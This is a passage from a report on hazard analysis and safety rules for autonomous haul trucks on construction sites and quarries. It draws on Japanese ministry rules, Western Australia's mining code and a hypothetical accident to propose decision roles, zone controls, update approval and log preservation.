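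SafeAI uses two further methods. Failure modes and effects analysis covers individual components. For example, if the computer loses power, the truck must detect the loss and stop immediately. Layers of protection analysis lists the barriers between a hazard and an injury. At the test quarry, these are the site procedures, a remote stop and the truck's perception. Brosque and Halder state that each layer should be independent of the others.

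The chance that all three layers fail together depends on whether they are independent. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But a supervisor who relies on the truck's perception system for alerts will usually miss whatever that system misses. Those two layers then act as one, and the combined failure rate rises to about one in 100. A contractor should count the remote stop as a separate layer only if the supervisor has another way to see the danger, such as a fixed camera.

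SafeAI ran thousands of hours of simulations and also tested the vehicle itself. The study does not report test results or how many hazards STPA found that other methods missed. It is a useful account of how a company can carry out the analysis, but it provides only weak evidence that the analysis makes trucks safer.

### Machines that work together

SafeAI's example has one driverless truck and a loader with a driver. Several autonomous machines together can create hazards that studying each machine alone would not reveal. The University of York investigated this with Volvo Construction Equipment in SUCCESS, a project on a partly automated quarry. The team analysed hazards for the whole fleet and studied one scenario in detail, in which a person takes over a machine remotely. It also began adapting Volvo's training simulators to help demonstrate safety. Other work in progress covered geofences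 for managing changing risks and the safety of automated haulers travelling in convoy. York mentions several insights from the hazard work and two published papers but does not list the hazards it found, so its account is better evidence of which situations need study than of how to make them safe.

Taking remote control of one truck can create risks for the rest of the fleet. If the four-truck supervisor takes over a stuck truck, nobody is watching the other three as they keep moving, and the one behind may have planned its route on the assumption that the stuck truck would drive itself. MHLW's *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ* (2026), an interim report on unmanned machines by an expert panel at Japan's labour ministry, addresses the lack of supervision. It proposes that a person should drive only one machine remotely at a time, and that someone who takes over a machine while supervising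 others should first hand the others to a colleague or bring them to a safe stop.

That proposal conflicts with the reason many contractors automate. *自動施工の取組について*, a progress report on automated construction by Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT, describes a beach restoration job in which one operator loaded a tracked dump truck with a remotely controlled excavator, then ordered the truck to drive itself to the unloading point. The ministry counts running two machines with one person as a benefit. But if the operator began digging again while the truck was moving, nobody was giving the truck full attention, and by the panel's reasoning the job would have needed a second person or a pause in digging. The arrangement covered about a tenth of the material and took roughly 1.5 times as long as conventional work, so a pause would have added to an existing delay.

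### The Japanese and Western Australian rules

MLIT's *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024), the first version of its safety rules for automated construction, starts from the principle that the construction company bears primary responsibility for its site. The rules describe standard measures, and a contractor may replace one that doesn't suit the site with another that reduces the risk as much. Before the rules existed, each contractor had to explain its own measures to the labour inspection office and get the office's consent, according to MLIT's earlier presentation *建設機械施工の自動化・自律化について*. MLIT's *来年度の取り組み方針について*, a plan for the following year's work, explains that the ministry has since revised the rules to make clear that the machine's designer and the people running each site must both assess the risks.

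The rules cover only sites that separate people from autonomous machines. MLIT lists sites where the two work together as a subject for later study, so the rules offer no model for an excavator that works without barriers, such as the one Bedrock Robotics advertises.

Western Australia's code covers mines and quarries, but its sections on software and changes are more detailed. A court can use it as evidence of what people knew about a risk and its controls. The code excludes remote operations centres, which is odd because the supervisor may sit far from the machines.

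The code's legal references are also old. On its web page for the code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, the regulator WorkSafe Western Australia still cited a 1994 Act and 1995 regulations when it last updated the page in February 2025. Mines in the state now come under the Work Health and Safety Act 2020. The state approved its August 2026 code on mine roads and traffic under that Act, according to Inside State Government's *New Code of Practice released for WA mining sector safety*.

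To get an autonomous operation accepted under the 2015 code, a company sends the regulator a project management plan covering the system's limits, the autonomous and manual areas, the commissioning tests, the training and the means of investigating failures. According to Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022), the 2022 mines regulations instead require the operator to have a safety management system in place before mining begins. The plan's headings are still a good checklist for a contractor's safety case.

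### Entering the zone

MLIT divides a site into three kinds of area. Autonomous machines work in the unmanned area. A restricted area surrounds it, wide enough to contain a machine that moves unexpectedly, and the manned area is beyond that. A contractor can leave out the restricted area if a strong fence, an obstacle or the terrain stops machines from getting out. At the edge, the contractor can set up a transfer area where ordinary dump trucks enter briefly to load or unload, as long as their drivers stay in the cab.

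Before the areas change, the contractor must tell everyone involved what will change and when. In the invented accident, this rule would have required the site manager to warn the supervisor, the surveyor and her employer. It does not expressly require anyone to correct the trucks' map. A contractor could follow the rule by announcing the change at the morning meeting and still leave the old boundary in the software.

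The labour ministry panel also considers how reliable the boundary is. It multiplies the likelihood that people would enter, given the surroundings, by the likelihood that the barrier fails to stop them. Suppose 20 people a day would take a short cut through the zone if it had no fence, and the fence turns back 99 in every 100. Someone would then enter about once every five days. If the site manager removes a length of the fence, entries could approach 20 a day. The panel wants contractors to reconsider the zone after such changes, and a third party to assess any zone that a contractor relies on without further protection.

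Sensors can also help keep a machine's mapped boundary consistent with the physical one on site. In a Japanese site test described in MLIT's *建設機械施工の自動化・遠隔化に係る現場検証 検証概要*, the contractor Fujita and its partners marked the boundary with reflective cones. A remotely controlled excavator detected the cones with lidar and stopped 2.5 m before them, while watchers carried emergency stop buttons. If the trucks in the accident had detected the fence in the same way, they would have treated its new position as the limit. However, the test showed that the size and angle of the reflectors needed attention, and anyone who moved the cones outwards would also enlarge the area in which the machine could operate.

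MLIT describes monitoring the boundary as desirable, not compulsory, but a contractor that monitors an unmanned area must appoint someone responsible for it. Otherwise, a contractor could install a camera that nobody is obliged to watch.

### Changing mode, losing contact and restarting

People can get hurt when they misunderstand which mode a machine is in. The two workers who approached stopped trucks at a Western Australian mine in 2019 believed the trucks could not move. SafeAI requires several separate steps to switch a truck from manual to autonomous mode, so that a single mistake cannot switch it. MLIT requires a light or similar display that shows the machine's state, and recommends putting up a diagram in break areas to explain the lights. Such a diagram might have helped at the mine, where the workers did not notice the trucks' mode lights.

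Making a machine unable to move protects people better than a display does. In hearings before the labour ministry panel, the Japan Federation of Construction Contractors described how, when several unmanned machines work together, all of them are stopped before anyone enters to deal with a fault. This loses more production than stopping one machine, but the person entering doesn't have to work out which machines are safe.

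MLIT requires a machine to stop automatically if it loses contact with its control system. When the signal returns, the machine must stay stopped until someone has checked that the surroundings are safe. This rule addresses what went wrong at the Goonyella mine, where a truck reversed into an excavator after its connection came back. MLIT also requires that starting the engine not set the machine moving. It recommends that contractors consider a second radio link for emergency stops, so that one failure does not disable both ordinary control and the remote stop.

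Western Australia's code sets a more general standard, that controls should make the operation at least as safe as a manned one, even after a loss of communications. The code also identifies the danger that someone may restart a machine remotely without knowing what is around it. The mine should report to the regulator if a machine starts before the "all clear", but not if a machine fails to start. This distinction is sensible because an unexpected start can kill someone, while a failure to start costs money.

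Neither document specifies who on a construction site gives the all clear. A supervisor may see most of a truck on camera but not a fitter crouching behind a wheel. The safest arrangement is for a person on the ground to confirm that the area is empty before the supervisor presses start, and for either of them to be able to refuse.

### Approving updates and keeping logs

The software update in the hypothetical accident exposes a gap in MLIT's first version. Sellers and contractors need the manufacturer's permission to modify a machine or its program in a way that weakens the manufacturer's protections. This rule bars a contractor from disabling a detector to save time, but it does not cover an update from the software's own maker that weakens the detector's effect.

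MLIT's rules on information would have been more useful. They require sellers, defined to include companies that lease or rent machines, to pass on the manufacturer's information to contractors and users. The equipment hirer in the accident did not pass on the supplier's note.

Under Western Australia's code, operators and builders should approve changes to the design or configuration before anyone installs them, then review and test the result. The system should control who can make changes and when, and someone should log each change. During commissioning, test results should identify the software version, so that the trials with dummies cannot count as evidence for software installed later. The code also lists failure to communicate an update and failure to update survey plans as risks to consider. That list, which was available to mine planners in 2015, covers both of the changes that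 combined to injure the surveyor.

Investigators can use a log only if it has been preserved. European law will require manufacturers to keep certain records, but a site also holds radio messages, supervisor screen histories and several versions of the map. MLIT's first version requires a method for recording training but does not require contractors to preserve machine logs. After an injury, the contractor should have a named person copy the data from the truck and the control system before anyone restarts the truck or installs another update. The supplier should not be the only company with a copy, because its decision may be under investigation.

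### Who decides what on the surveyor's site

The following table applies these procedures to the four trucks. It adds one role, an automation coordinator who works for the principal contractor. MLIT is preparing to train people under that title to help construction companies adopt automated machines, and its draft course covers the technology, safety rules and site planning. The coordinator's authority over software is this report's suggestion for the example, not part of MLIT's rules.

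| Decision | Who may make it | What they must know | Who can overrule it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the trucks for the day | Supervisor | That the fence matches the map and the trucks run the approved software | Site manager or coordinator, by keeping the trucks parked | Time, map and software version |
| Move a fence | Site manager, once the supervisor confirms that the trucks have stopped | Where the trucks can drive and who walks nearby | Supervisor, by refusing to restart before the map is correct | Photograph, new map and names of people told |
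| Let someone into the zone | Supervisor | Who is entering, where, and that nearby trucks cannot move | Site manager, by refusing entry | Names, and times in and out |
| Install new software | Coordinator | What a truck will do when it may have detected a person | Site manager, by keeping the old version | Supplier's note, test results and approval |
| Stop a truck | Anyone on site | Only that something may be wrong | Nobody | Time and reason |
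| Restart a truck or change its mode | Supervisor, with a person on the ground | Why it stopped, and that nobody is near it | The person on the ground | Cause, check and both names |
| Return a truck to work after an injury | Principal contractor's senior manager | The cause, and that someone has copied the logs | The safety regulator | Findings and corrections |

The entry for moving a fence, which covers the first change, would probably have prevented the injury on its own. The trucks would have stopped before the crane arrived, and the supervisor would have kept them parked until the map showed the new boundary. The strip would then have been outside the zone, so even the updated trucks would not have driven across it.

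The entry for new software would have helped the coordinator catch the second change, but only if the coordinator asked about uncertain detections. The contractor wanted fewer stops, so a coordinator who saw "improved handling of dust" on a form might have gladly signed it. A test would make the choice harder to overlook. If the coordinator watched a truck keep rolling towards a half-hidden dummy in an empty yard, it would be hard for anyone to call the change a minor improvement later.

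The supplier installed the update remotely overnight, so the contractor's written procedure could not have stopped it on its own. The hire contract has to prohibit unapproved updates, and the truck should not be able to enter autonomous mode if its software differs from the approved version. The daily start check is a fallback that would reveal a new version number before the first load.

The table also adds to the supervisor's duties. A person who already spends 40% of the time dealing with interventions cannot also manage a busy gate. The contractor could appoint a second person to control entry or pause the trucks whenever somebody needs to come in. Without either measure, the supervisor could be blamed for more but would have very little control over what happens.

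### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Detailed safety cases have failed. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service was safe anyway, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

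Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. STPA does this by starting from losses and searching for ways they could occur.

That changes the question, but the author still has an interest in the answer. SafeAI analysed its own truck, chose its own example and published two requirements that cannot both be met. The Wilpinjong coal mine rejected collision avoidance for manned machines in its risk assessment, then installed it on the excavator after the collision with a dozer. A written analysis can record a danger correctly and still serve to justify the decision the company preferred.

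Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written by people who know the operation. By that standard, a contractor's case for four trucks should be short enough for the supervisor to read and dispute. Independent review is another remedy. Western Australia's code mentions independent auditing as an option, while the Japanese panel would require outside assessment if a contractor relied entirely on keeping people out of a zone. A reviewer paid by the supplier may be reluctant to find serious faults, so the principal contractor or the client should choose the reviewer. The reviewer could also have a specific task, such as finding a route someone could take to reach a moving truck unnoticed.

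There is little evidence that these remedies prevent injuries. MLIT reported no serious safety accidents on its automated jobs. In March 2026 it counted four of these jobs in the 2024 financial year and nine in 2025, including some that were still planned. That is far too few to show that the injury rate is low. The jobs also kept people away from the machines, and this separation, rather than the documents, may be the main reason there were no serious accidents.

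A contractor can still test whether its own procedures work. Western Australia's code recommends regular drills for emergency plans, and a contractor could test its decision table in the same way. Once a month, with the trucks parked and the zone empty, the coordinator could move one marker or load an unapproved software version before the start check. If the supervisor signs the sheet without noticing the change, the contractor learns that the signature is not reliable evidence of a correct setup before anyone depends on it.
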